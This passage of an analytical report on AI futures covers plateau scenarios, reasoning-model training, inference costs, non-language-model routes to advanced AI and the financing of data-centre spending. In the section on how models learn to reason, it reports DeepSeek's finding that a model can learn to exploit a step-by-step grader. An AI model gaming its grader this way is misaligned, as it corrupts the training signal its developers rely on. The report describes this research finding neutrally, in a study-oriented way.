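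Writers could keep a plateau scenario from ageing quickly by setting its ceiling relative to a dated measurement, for example twice the best time horizon in the month of publication. GO-Science's 2026 capability scores are similarly relative to that year's systems. The measurement also needs room to rise, which rules out METR's current tasks for horizons beyond about two working days.

The scenario should specify which kind of plateau it describes. If the loss has stopped falling, laboratories need a new method, and the scenario has to state whether they get one. If usefulness has stopped rising, benchmark scores may still improve for some time. If compute has stopped growing, algorithms may still improve, so the best estimate is slow progress rather than none.

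A plateau scenario should allow for uneven progress. The OECD's AI as a Narrow Tool, a variant of Progress Stalls, is closer to the sceptics' current case than Progress Stalls itself. In that variant, AI gets better at problems such as coding and mathematics but not at other work, and it can't link tasks to reach larger goals. With updated software figures, the variant would describe an economy in which programming changes quickly while teaching, management and care change slowly. An education ministry or a health department would plan differently for that than for a uniform slowdown, because it could replace staff in some occupations but not in others.

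## Reasoning models and the shift to compute at the time of use

While commentators argued about whether larger pretraining runs were still worthwhile, developers found another way to use compute to make models more capable. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Much of the progress since then has come from training models to reason and from the extra compute they use for each answer. This shift also tests the scenario method, because it came within a year of the UK's first set of scenarios.

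### How developers train a model to reason

Developers start with a pretrained model and a large collection of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or programming tasks with automated tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, showing its working before giving an answer, and a program marks the answers. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts, and the cycle repeats with new problems.

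*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the method in detail. The algorithm compares each attempt at a problem with the model's other attempts at it. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed and each success earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25, so a successful attempt is 0.75 above average and a failed one is 0.25 below. The algorithm makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to that difference, after some rescaling. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

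A model can learn to reason without being shown how. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, an experimental version of its R1 model, only for giving correct answers and using the required format. Its responses still grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, because longer working earned the reward more often, and it began to check its own steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its working was hard to read and mixed several languages, so DeepSeek trained the final R1 on some worked examples first.

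Hobbs and colleagues describe developers as rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers, which researchers call process supervision. DeepSeek tried this and reported that it didn't work well at scale, partly because a model can learn to exploit the step grader. OpenAI hasn't published its training method for o1. DeepSeek's R1 shows that grading only the final answer can be enough, so the method can be used in any field where answers can be checked reliably and automatically. The need for such checks also explains why progress has been fastest in mathematics and coding.

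### Accuracy and compute per answer

In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with the compute used for its reinforcement learning and with the compute it used on each problem. The table adds results for its successor, o3, on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test reasoning on unfamiliar tasks.

| Model and test | Compute per problem | Score |
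|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AIME 2024 | One answer, no long working | 12% |
| o1, AIME 2024 | One attempt | 74% |
| o1, AIME 2024 | 64 attempts, most common answer | 83% |
| o1, AIME 2024 | 1,000 attempts, ranked by a scoring model | 93% |
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | Lower setting | 75.7% |
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 172 times the lower setting | 87.5% |

Taking the most common answer from several attempts helps when right answers agree and wrong ones differ from one another. It helps little with an essay or a business plan, where no two attempts match and it is hard to judge which is correct.

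The first step, from a short answer to a long chain of reasoning, brought by far the largest gain. After that, o1 needed 64 times as much compute to gain 9 points, and o3 needed 172 times as much to gain 12. Returns to compute per answer diminish much as returns to pretraining do.

When a model reasons at length, it takes fewer answers for the compute spent on use to match the compute spent on training. The invented 100-billion-parameter model reached that point after 30 billion answers of 1,000 tokens. DeepSeek reported that its May 2025 update of R1 used an average of 23,000 tokens on each question from the 2025 AIME, up from 12,000 for the original, while accuracy rose from 70% to 87.5%. At 23,000 tokens an answer, the invented model would match its training compute after about 1.3 billion answers, or fewer than two for each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, compared with 38 each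 for 1,000-token answers. Most questions don't need so much reasoning, and developers now let the user or the software choose how long the model thinks.

The newest systems combine long reasoning with tools, so a model can write code, run it, read the error and try again for hours. GO-Science lists reasoning before acting among the main changes since its first set of scenarios. Over the same period, the time horizons METR measures rose and models saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier. These results show that the approach kept working on problems well beyond school competitions, but they can't show how much of the gain came from reasoning training, because larger models, better algorithms and better software arrived at the same time.

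### What the scenario writers of 2023 expected

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2025), which GO-Science wrote in October 2023, treats compute at the time of use as a cost. It notes that companies need compute "for training and use", that disruption to the chip supply could limit deployment, and that the cost of running a model rises with the square of the prompt's length. It does not suggest that a trained model might give better answers if it used more compute on each one.

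The paper came close to this idea in its discussion of planning. It reported that language models produced better plans when users challenged them and asked for refinements. Each refinement is another run of the model, so this is a small example of using more inference to improve accuracy. The paper also cited *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, in its footnotes, but only as evidence that prompts affect performance. In that study, GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of number puzzles when it wrote out its steps once, and 74% when software made it explore and evaluate many partial solutions.

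According to the UK government paper, experts disagreed over whether progress would need only more compute and data with existing architectures, or also new architectures and algorithms. Reasoning models fit neither view neatly, because they kept the existing architecture but changed the algorithm and still needed a great deal of compute.

GO-Science made a similar assumption in its first scenario set, dated January 2024. It treated further capability gains as one of the "more certain" drivers behind all five scenarios, because the next models would use about ten times as much training compute. It considered a new architecture as another possible source of acceleration, and noted that developers were trying new training methods for planning and reasoning without knowing which, if any, would succeed. It correctly predicted better models, but its explanation was incomplete. By the time the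 UK published the set in April 2025, o1 had been available for seven months.

Leopold Aschenbrenner did better in *Situational Awareness*, published three months before o1. He argued that models were using only a few hundred tokens on a problem, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, and might learn to use millions. He guessed that 10,000 times more compute per answer could match the benefit of 1,000 times more pretraining compute.

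Researchers had been measuring the exchange for years:

- Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), had a model write 100 solutions and a second model pick the best. The gain was about as large as that from a model 30 times bigger.
- Andy Jones, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), found that ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more compute during play in the game of Hex.
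- Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), surveyed techniques that exchange one kind of compute for the other, and discussed what this meant for policy.

A careful reader of this literature in 2023 could have listed compute at the time of use as an uncertainty. Predicting o1 would have been much harder, because most earlier techniques wrapped extra software around a model that hadn't learned to reason at length. The omission had a limited effect on the UK scenarios' descriptions of outcomes such as autonomy and planning, which apply whatever technique produces them. It weakened their account of compute more, because they linked compute mainly to training and to who could afford it.

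### How later sets took it in

The scenario sets that followed o1 all had to account for it. In *AI 2027*, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer at once, so the compute available for running models determines the size of its workforce. Romeo Dean's accompanying forecast divides the company's compute among training, experiments, synthetic data and serving customers.

Hobbs and colleagues devote a section of their key uncertainties to reasoning training and inference compute. They attribute most progress from 2012 to 2023 to larger training runs, and say that reasoning training and longer thinking after deployment also contributed in 2024 and 2025. Their main question is whether skills learned on checkable problems will carry over to other work. AI as a Narrow Tool describes a world in which those skills don't carry over.

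GO-Science accounted for reasoning models but gave less attention to the compute they use. In the 2026 narratives, compute at the time of use mostly limits adoption, as in Open Frontier, and in Slow Burn it doesn't limit even that. The capability axis gives each scenario one score, which describes the most capable general-purpose systems. A single score made sense when everyone who used a model got roughly the same capability, but it is less adequate now that a laboratory can spend hundreds of times more on a problem than an ordinary customer does. In the same scenario, a national research institute and a small law firm could have the same software and get very different capability from it. A scenario could show this with two capability levels, one for the best systems at any price and one for the same systems at the price of an ordinary subscription.

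### A new paradigm, built on the old one

Hobbs and colleagues call reasoning training a "notable departure from the previous paradigm". By the four-part definition they are right, because reasoning models changed every part except the architecture, though some parts changed more than others. Developers had already used reinforcement learning with human ratings to make chatbots more helpful, but it became a main source of capability. The training data now included large sets of problems with checkable answers, although nearly all of a model's knowledge still came from human text.

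The new method also kept pretraining as its first stage. DeepSeek trained R1 from its existing language model, V3, on the kind of chips it already had, and released it four months after o1. This was the quick kind of paradigm change, in which researchers can use existing hardware and models. It shows that methods can change without a stall in progress, but it is little guide to a change that discards pretraining or needs different chips.

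### What changed for scenarios

The cost of each use now varies widely. In early 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and $60 for o1, including o1's hidden reasoning tokens. A 500-token answer from GPT-4o cost half a cent, while an o1 answer with 10,000 reasoning tokens cost 60 cents, or 120 times as much. Scenario writers who assume AI is cheap to run need to specify which kind of use they mean.

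Capability also became less closely tied to training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. The paper argued that, at the time, adding reasoning training to a smaller model brought larger gains than another very large pretraining run, and that OpenAI was under pressure to release quickly. Reasoning training on a model of GPT-4.5's size would have needed more compute and more time.

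Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 is an estimate, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that GPT-5's low price could reflect marketing as well as a smaller model. If Epoch AI is right, a planner who tracked only the size of OpenAI's flagship training runs would have seen a decline just as capability rose. Rules that apply only above a threshold of training compute can miss gains in capability for the same reason. Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet confirm that, since the largest run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's.

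Final training runs are now only one of several competing uses of a laboratory's compute. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year. About $2 billion went to running models for users, and most of the rest went to research, with only a small part for the final training runs of released models. Reasoning training further blurs the line between training and serving, because much of its compute is used to generate attempts, which is the same computation as answering a customer. A laboratory short of chips can therefore move them between training and serving more easily than before, so users might first notice slower progress at the frontier as slower service or tighter limits.

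### Has reasoning training reached its limit?

Reasoning training began as a tiny share of training compute, which let it grow much faster than the total. Josh You of Epoch AI pointed out in *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) that this couldn't last. OpenAI said it had used ten times as much compute to train o3 to reason as it had for o1. A few more steps of that size would use up all the compute available for training, after which reasoning training could grow only as fast as total training compute.

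Hobbs and colleagues rely on this argument when they put the limit in 2026. They write that the earlier growth was tenfold a year, but in a chart note they say the tenfold step from o1 to o3 took four months, which would be a thousandfold a year if it continued. The rate affects the date of the limit, because if reasoning training started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after two years at tenfold a year and after eight months at a thousandfold.

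At least one developer seems to have reached parity early. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its presentation showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining. With total compute fixed, xAI could at most have doubled its reinforcement learning, and only by giving up pretraining. No laboratory has published a comparable breakdown for its leading 2026 models, but OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run that summer shows that such runs had become major projects.

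The expected slowdown hasn't appeared in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which has risen faster since GPT-5 than it did before, and METR's tasks can no longer be used to tell whether a slowdown has occurred. So the limit on compute was probably real, but something compensated for it. Hobbs and colleagues had noted that specialised hardware and more efficient training could still raise effective compute. Growth in total training compute and longer thinking at the time of use could have helped too. None of these removes the limit, and a scenario for 2030 shouldn't extend the time-horizon growth of 2024 and 2025 as though reasoning training could expand from a tiny base again.

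### The dispute over inference costs

Toby Ord thinks this one-time expansion explains much of the recent progress and that further progress will be expensive. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared the two curves OpenAI had published for o1. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in compute per answer. Matching the gain from 100 times more compute per answer would therefore take 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. He estimated that matching the gain from one GPT generation, or about 100 times more pretraining compute, would take roughly a millionfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. The first millionfold increase was affordable because the starting point was so small, but another would cost a million times as much as today's largest runs.

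On this view, most of the remaining gains have to come from longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every task, whereas the cost of pretraining is spread over all users. If Ord is right, the first AI systems to match skilled professionals may cost more than the professionals do, and there may be too little compute to run many of them.

Epoch AI's researchers doubt that the burden will last. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), they found that the price of reaching a given test score had fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. For example, R1 scored about the same as o1 on the 2024 AIME, but DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI charged $60. Developers can also reduce the compute needed by training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, or by teaching a model to reach the same answer in fewer steps.

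Epoch AI's price series has two weaknesses as a reply to Ord. It measures the price per token, so it misses the growth in the number of tokens per answer. Prices also include profit margins, and OpenAI's margin probably explains part of the price gap between o1 and R1. Ord's calculation is also limited because it relies on the slopes of two curves for one early model on one mathematics test, and later training methods may be more efficient.

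The two sides are also partly answering different questions. A company that wants to automate invoices needs a fixed level of capability, which Epoch AI's evidence suggests will soon be cheap. A laboratory that wants thousands of the best available AI researchers has to pay the frontier price every year, so Ord's argument applies to it more strongly. *AI 2027* depends on the laboratory's case, because its leading company runs a very large number of copies of its newest model almost as soon as it has trained it.

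Suppose a system first does a $400 professional task for $1,000 of compute. If the cost falls ninefold a year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's study, the system becomes cheaper than the professional after about five months. If it falls only twofold a year, that takes about 16 months. Both are well within a five-year scenario, as long as the task stays the same and the cost keeps falling. Ord's argument is therefore a better reason to delay the mass displacement in Transformation Economy, which GO-Science dates from 2029 onwards, than to rule it out.

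## Routes to advanced AI that do not run through language models

Reasoning models are developed quite differently from earlier language models, but they still start as language models trained on human text. Some researchers think this starting point is the obstacle to advanced AI. They propose starting instead from video, an agent's own experience, computer programs or the workings of the brain.

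### Learned world models

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, argues that systems trained to predict text won't reach human-level intelligence, because text omits most of what people know about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model's training text contains. He has since founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, a Paris company that raised about $1 billion in early 2026 to pursue this idea.

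A world model is a network that predicts how a situation will change, for example after an action. Predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which predicts a summary instead. Encoders turn the visible and hidden parts of a video into lists of numbers, and a predictor learns to predict the hidden part's list from the visible part's. The training procedure has to prevent the encoders from giving every video the same list, which would make prediction trivial. To act, the system uses the model to simulate many sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to its goal.

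Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is the best-known test of world models. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms controlled by the model picked up and placed new objects in unfamiliar surroundings in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but each task was short, and prediction errors build up over longer plans. The main objection is that nobody has shown how a model that can move objects would learn abstract reasoning, and developers of language models can add video to their training data. Hobbs and colleagues mention world models only as a promising approach for robots.

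### Agents that learn from their own experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that an AI trained on human data can't go far beyond what people already know. They want agents that act in the world over long periods and learn from measured results. A health assistant, for example, would learn from its user's sleep and heart rate. According to *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the central idea is that the data must keep improving along with the agent, and that only the agent's own experience makes this possible.

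AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Most work lacks the reliable checker that mathematics has. *Echo* (2026) identifies this as the fundamental difficulty for agents in open environments, where no automatic signal shows whether an action achieved its purpose. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) partly addresses this by training the agent on the states that follow its own actions, without any reward. This can teach an agent what its actions do, but not which results people want. Gathering experience also takes time. A company that tries a new pricing policy, for example, may wait months for the outcome.

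### Program synthesis and hybrids

Program synthesis means searching for a short program that solves a problem. A program that works can apply to cases of any size, and people can read and check it. The difficulty is that there are far too many candidates to try. With 50 possible instructions, there are about 10^34 programs of 20 instructions.

Hybrid systems use a neural network to guide a search. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), a language model suggested extra points and lines for a geometry problem, and a rule-based program worked out what followed from them. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier method. The company's AlphaEvolve (2025) had language models rewrite programs, scored the results automatically and kept the best. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than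 the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

The main objection is that general language models may make specialized systems unnecessary. In 2025, a year after AlphaProof's result, language models reached gold-medal standard at the same olympiad while writing their proofs in ordinary language.

### Brain-inspired learning

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects there to be a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He cites the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit in a small genome, yet it enabled people to invent farming and computers. He thinks language models get most of their power from imitating text, which teaches them skills quickly but stops helping near the limit of existing human knowledge. A brain-like system, in his view,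 would work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language with its own grammar.

Byrnes guesses that training such a system would take about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new system would need about 2 × 10^22. One H100 could supply that in under eight months, or ten in just over three weeks. He also expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive result and superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything. He estimates that superintelligence is roughly 5 to 25 years away.

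No strong result supports this yet. Byrnes concedes that theories of the cortex disagree and that the simulations based on them are toy models. The most publicised recent attempt, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025), had only 27 million parameters and took its two-speed structure from the brain. It scored 32% on a hidden version of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it and found that the brain-inspired structure contributed very little.

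Byrnes expects the right algorithm to look unimportant until shortly before it succeeds, so weak results now are not evidence for or against his view, and planners have little to monitor.

The main objection appears in a reader comment under the essay. The commenter expects a wasteful version to come before the efficient one, perhaps combined with language models and running on a huge cluster, and to automate much AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The commenter adds that the core of today's language models would fit in a 30-page guide, but getting from that core to current systems still took years. In the essay, Byrnes responds to an earlier form of this argument by saying that a slow transition needs a bottleneck that research can't quickly remove, and that he doesn't see one.

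The brain shows that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but not that a small team will find it soon or that the first version will be efficient.

### Brain emulation

Brain emulation would copy a brain without requiring researchers to understand how it works. They would scan it in enough detail to map its connections, then simulate the cells on a computer. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and a simulation based on it correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and trigger feeding.

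Emulating a human brain from its wiring would mean mapping about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly has. One cubic millimetre of human cortex produced 1.4 petabytes of images, and at that rate a whole brain would produce about 1.7 million petabytes. The Large Hadron Collider produces 30 petabytes a year, according to the science review *Inference*. A wiring map also omits much of how the cells behave. Biologists have had a map of the roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986 and still can't reproduce the worm's full behaviour.

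### When a language model is part of the system

Several of these routes already use language models, which makes it hard to say when the paradigm has changed.

| Route | Main change to the recipe | Language model in the leading result |
|---|---|---|
| World models | Learns from video by predicting summaries | None in the robot planner |
| Experience | Data come from the agent's own actions | AlphaProof starts from one |
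| Program synthesis and hybrids | More compute goes to search | Proposes the steps |
| Brain-inspired learning | New learning method, far less compute | None |
| Brain emulation | Scanning replaces training | None |

The architecture often changes least. V-JEPA 2 and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model both use transformer layers, though neither is a language model.

The paradigm hasn't changed if a developer would still improve a system more by spending the next large increase in compute on a better language model than on the rest of the system. By that test, AlphaEvolve belongs to the current paradigm, since it relies on language models for its ideas. AlphaProof is closer to the boundary because most of its skill came from practice, but so did much of the skill of reasoning models. If a language model served only as the interface to a world model that did the planning, the paradigm would have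 changed.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a case that looks like a new route but fails this test. Thirteen agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, spent 30 hours on a virtual island and kept notes in memory files. They then placed an average of 10.3 objects on a spire, compared with 3.5 for identical agents without the notes, though two of the experienced agents built shorter towers than any beginner. No parameters changed in either group, so the agents learned from experience through the language model reading its own notes.

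Language models might also discover the new method themselves. It would still be a new paradigm, because a paradigm is defined by how a system works, regardless of who invented it. Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, like a programming library, but says that even if he is wrong, his concern is the world after the paradigm changes.

Scenario writers need to consider whether automated researchers or people will discover the new method, because that affects when it arrives. If automated researchers find it, its arrival depends on how well language models scale and on the compute available to run them, so a stall in language models would also delay their replacement. If people find it with small experiments, it could arrive during a stall. In Kirgis and colleagues' two case studies, agents managed the engineering but not the research. This slightly favours human discovery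 in the near term but doesn't establish what agents will do in 2029.

### Scenarios before and after language models

Earlier writers gave other routes far more attention. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined five: artificial intelligence, brain emulation, biological enhancement of human thinking, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He compared how much warning each would give. Emulation needs scanners and computers that people can see coming, so he thought it wouldn't succeed within the next 15 years or so. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that someone would soon find the right insight and write an AI program on an ordinary personal computer. The economist Robin Hanson devoted *The Age of Em* (2016) to a future based on brain emulation.

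In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed an alternative to how AI is organised, rather than to how it learns. He argued that automated research could produce a comprehensive range of AI services, including ones that develop new services, without anyone building a single general agent. This looks partly right in 2026, because companies sell AI as many bounded tools. But most of those tools run on a few general language models, which Drexler's account didn't require.

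Recent scenario sets mostly treat other routes to advanced AI as a way progress might be kept from stalling. In the Progress Stalls scenario by Hobbs and colleagues, progress stalls partly because no innovation comparable to the transformer or reasoning models appears. They also cite the chance of such an innovation within five years as a reason to doubt that progress will slow. In their four scenarios, a new method mainly keeps the existing trend going, and none describes a different kind of AI changing the economy in a different way.

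GO-Science refers most clearly to another route in the 2040 outlook of its Slow Burn scenario, where a breakthrough that might surprise institutions could come from architectures "less reliant on scaling laws". Surprise is more likely in this scenario because by 2030 the leading developers concentrate on industrial construction and turning existing models into products.

Byrnes noticed a similar habit among AI safety researchers, who agree that the methods might change and then answer every other question as if they won't. Scenario writers can reasonably assume language models through 2030, because these models already work and a rival approach has little time to catch up. The case for that assumption is much weaker in outlooks to 2040.

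### Why compute matters more than architecture

Suppose a laboratory announces in 2029 that a world model can do most office work. If training took 10^28 FLOP, the largest data centre of late 2026 would need about eleven weeks for the run. Only a few companies could repeat it, governments would know which ones to contact, and the chip and power forecasts would still apply. If training took 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a university department could repeat it, and a credit crisis or chip shortage would do little to stop it. In either case, a finance ministry would face much the same problem if the system were brain-inspired instead of a world model.

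How quickly a new method spreads also depends on the compute needed to run it. Byrnes expects one gaming chip to be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and he thinks the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such AIs. In that case, the method could spread through the economy almost as soon as it worked. If each copy instead needed a rack of the newest chips, companies would have to ration it for years.

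The initial compute requirement may also fall quickly. The commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that early brain-like systems might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning. Closing that gap would take about six years if efficiency tripled each year, as it has for language models. Byrnes thinks that rate wouldn't apply, because he attributes much of it to language models' dependence on data and compute, and he expects existing neuroscience research to supply the missing details. Scenario writers who include a new route therefore need to choose both its initial compute requirement and how fast that requirement falls.

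Architecture still matters for some questions. World models would probably affect warehouses and factories earlier than language models do, and Byrnes expects brain-like systems to be much harder to make safe.

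## An investment bust

Frontier language models need new data centres every year, and several of the companies that build them now spend more cash than their operations bring in. An investment bust would be a large and lasting cut in spending on data centres. Falling share prices can lead to a bust but aren't one themselves. In the autumn of 2026, for example, AI shares fell sharply while capital expenditure (capex) kept rising.

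### Who pays for the data centres

Most of the money comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, which analysts call hyperscalers because they run vast data centres. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the analyst Charles Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by the four in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table combines his figures for their plans with quarterly results from the German investor articles *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) and *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026).

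| Company | Capex, third quarter | Capex planned for 2026 | Cloud revenue, third quarter | Cloud growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $77.3 billion | $220 billion | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | $39.4 billion, or $45.2 billion with finance leases | $170 billion | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $33.9 billion | $135–145 billion | – | – |

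These companies used to pay for construction out of retained earnings, which no longer cover the cost. In the third quarter, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow, the cash left after capex, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet's fell to minus $9.1 billion from $24.5 billion a year earlier. All four are still highly profitable because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years it is in use, even though the companies pay for it upfront. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta may raise $95 billion.

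Debt fills much of the gap. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' AI-related bonds will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Some borrowing stays off their balance sheets because a separate company borrows the money and builds the data centre, while the hyperscaler signs a long lease or guarantees the debt. The Bank estimates that hyperscalers' exposure, including such commitments, exceeds $4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*.

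AI laboratories raise money from private investors and, since November, from the stock market. When Anthropic filed for its listing, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

Chipmakers and cloud companies also buy stakes in laboratories that promise to buy their chips or computing services. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises the International Monetary Fund's review of 14 such deals since 2023. Investors supplied about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in return for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue.

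### The revenue that one year's capex needs

A rough calculation shows how much the data centres must earn. It uses the four companies' planned capex for 2026, about $730 billion, and assumes that:

- all of it is for AI;
- two-thirds buys chips and servers that last five years, and the rest buys buildings and power equipment that last 20;
- investors want a return of 10% a year;
- electricity, staff and other running costs take 30% of revenue.

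The two-thirds share is close to Microsoft's in the first half of 2026, but the other assumptions are guesses. The standard formula for repaying an investment in equal yearly amounts, with return r over n years, is:

yearly payment = investment × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Paying off the $487 billion of chips takes $128 billion a year, and paying off the $243 billion of buildings takes $29 billion. Only 70% of revenue is left after running costs, so covering the combined $157 billion requires about $224 billion in revenue a year for five years ($157 billion ÷ 0.7). Five years of capex at this level would require about $1.1 trillion in revenue a year.

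Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft's cloud businesses had revenue of $110 billion in the third quarter, about $39 billion more than a year earlier. That is an annualised increase of about $157 billion, or 70% of what is needed. The comparison is slightly unfair because the requirement includes Meta's capex, and Meta earns its return from advertising. Without Meta, the requirement falls to about $181 billion. Data centres also take time to fill, so revenue growth partly reflects earlier spending. In the third quarter of 2025 the four companies were spending about $450 billion a year, which would require an increase of about $139 billion.

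On these assumptions, cloud growth has been fast enough to justify last year's capex but not this year's. Bank of America expects hyperscalers to spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). To justify capex on that scale, yearly revenue would have to grow by about $357 billion, more than twice the current increase. Some of the current increase is unrelated to AI, and some is investors' money that the laboratories pass on to cloud companies.

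### The argument for a bust, and the replies

People who expect a bust argue that AI earns too little to pay for the data centres, that chips lose their value before revenue can catch up, and that suppliers' investments hide the shortfall. In their view, lenders will stop covering the shortfall once they notice it.

The latest evidence of lagging revenue is a *Wall Street Journal* report on 4 December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was almost 20% below its internal target (*Nvidia Aktie stürzt über 8 Prozent ab*, 2026). The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter (Inquisitr, *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide*, 2026). OpenAI could also have missed an ambitious target while still growing fast.

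Anthropic's audited-style disclosures to the regulator are better evidence and support the optimists. Its revenue rose 14-fold in a year, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and it made its first quarterly operating profit, close to $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported that compute and infrastructure costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55%. However, growth slowed in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. Customers are clearly paying for AI, but it is unclear whether revenue can keep growing as fast as capex.

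Short chip lifetimes raise the revenue needed to recover the investment. Microsoft now puts about 75% of its capex into short-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (聯合新聞網, Taiwan, 2026). If chips last three years instead of five, the revenue needed rises from $224 billion to about $320 billion a year. Even chips that work for five years may earn less each year, because newer ones are cheaper for the same performance. If their income falls in line with the recent 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar, a 2026 chip earns a third less every year. Its owner then has to recover most of the cost early, which raises the revenue needed in the first year to about $367 billion.

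The counterargument is that old chips keep their value while demand for computing exceeds what the cloud companies can supply, as Alphabet says it does. Smaller models also run well on older hardware. Microsoft can defend buying more chips as a way to earn revenue sooner. These arguments all depend on the shortage, so chip values would probably fall fastest just when revenue disappointed.

Circular finance makes it hard to tell how much of the demand is independent. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Anthropic also has many customers outside these deals, with nearly 12,000 organisations each spending at least $100,000 a year. The weakness is the size of the commitments. The *New York Times* counted agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional. Spread evenly, that is about $80 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue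 in the second quarter was running at $46 billion a year. If one laboratory fell short, suppliers that had invested in it would lose both revenue and the value of their stakes, and their lenders would be exposed. Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion, lost almost 10% of its market value on the day of the *Wall Street Journal* report.

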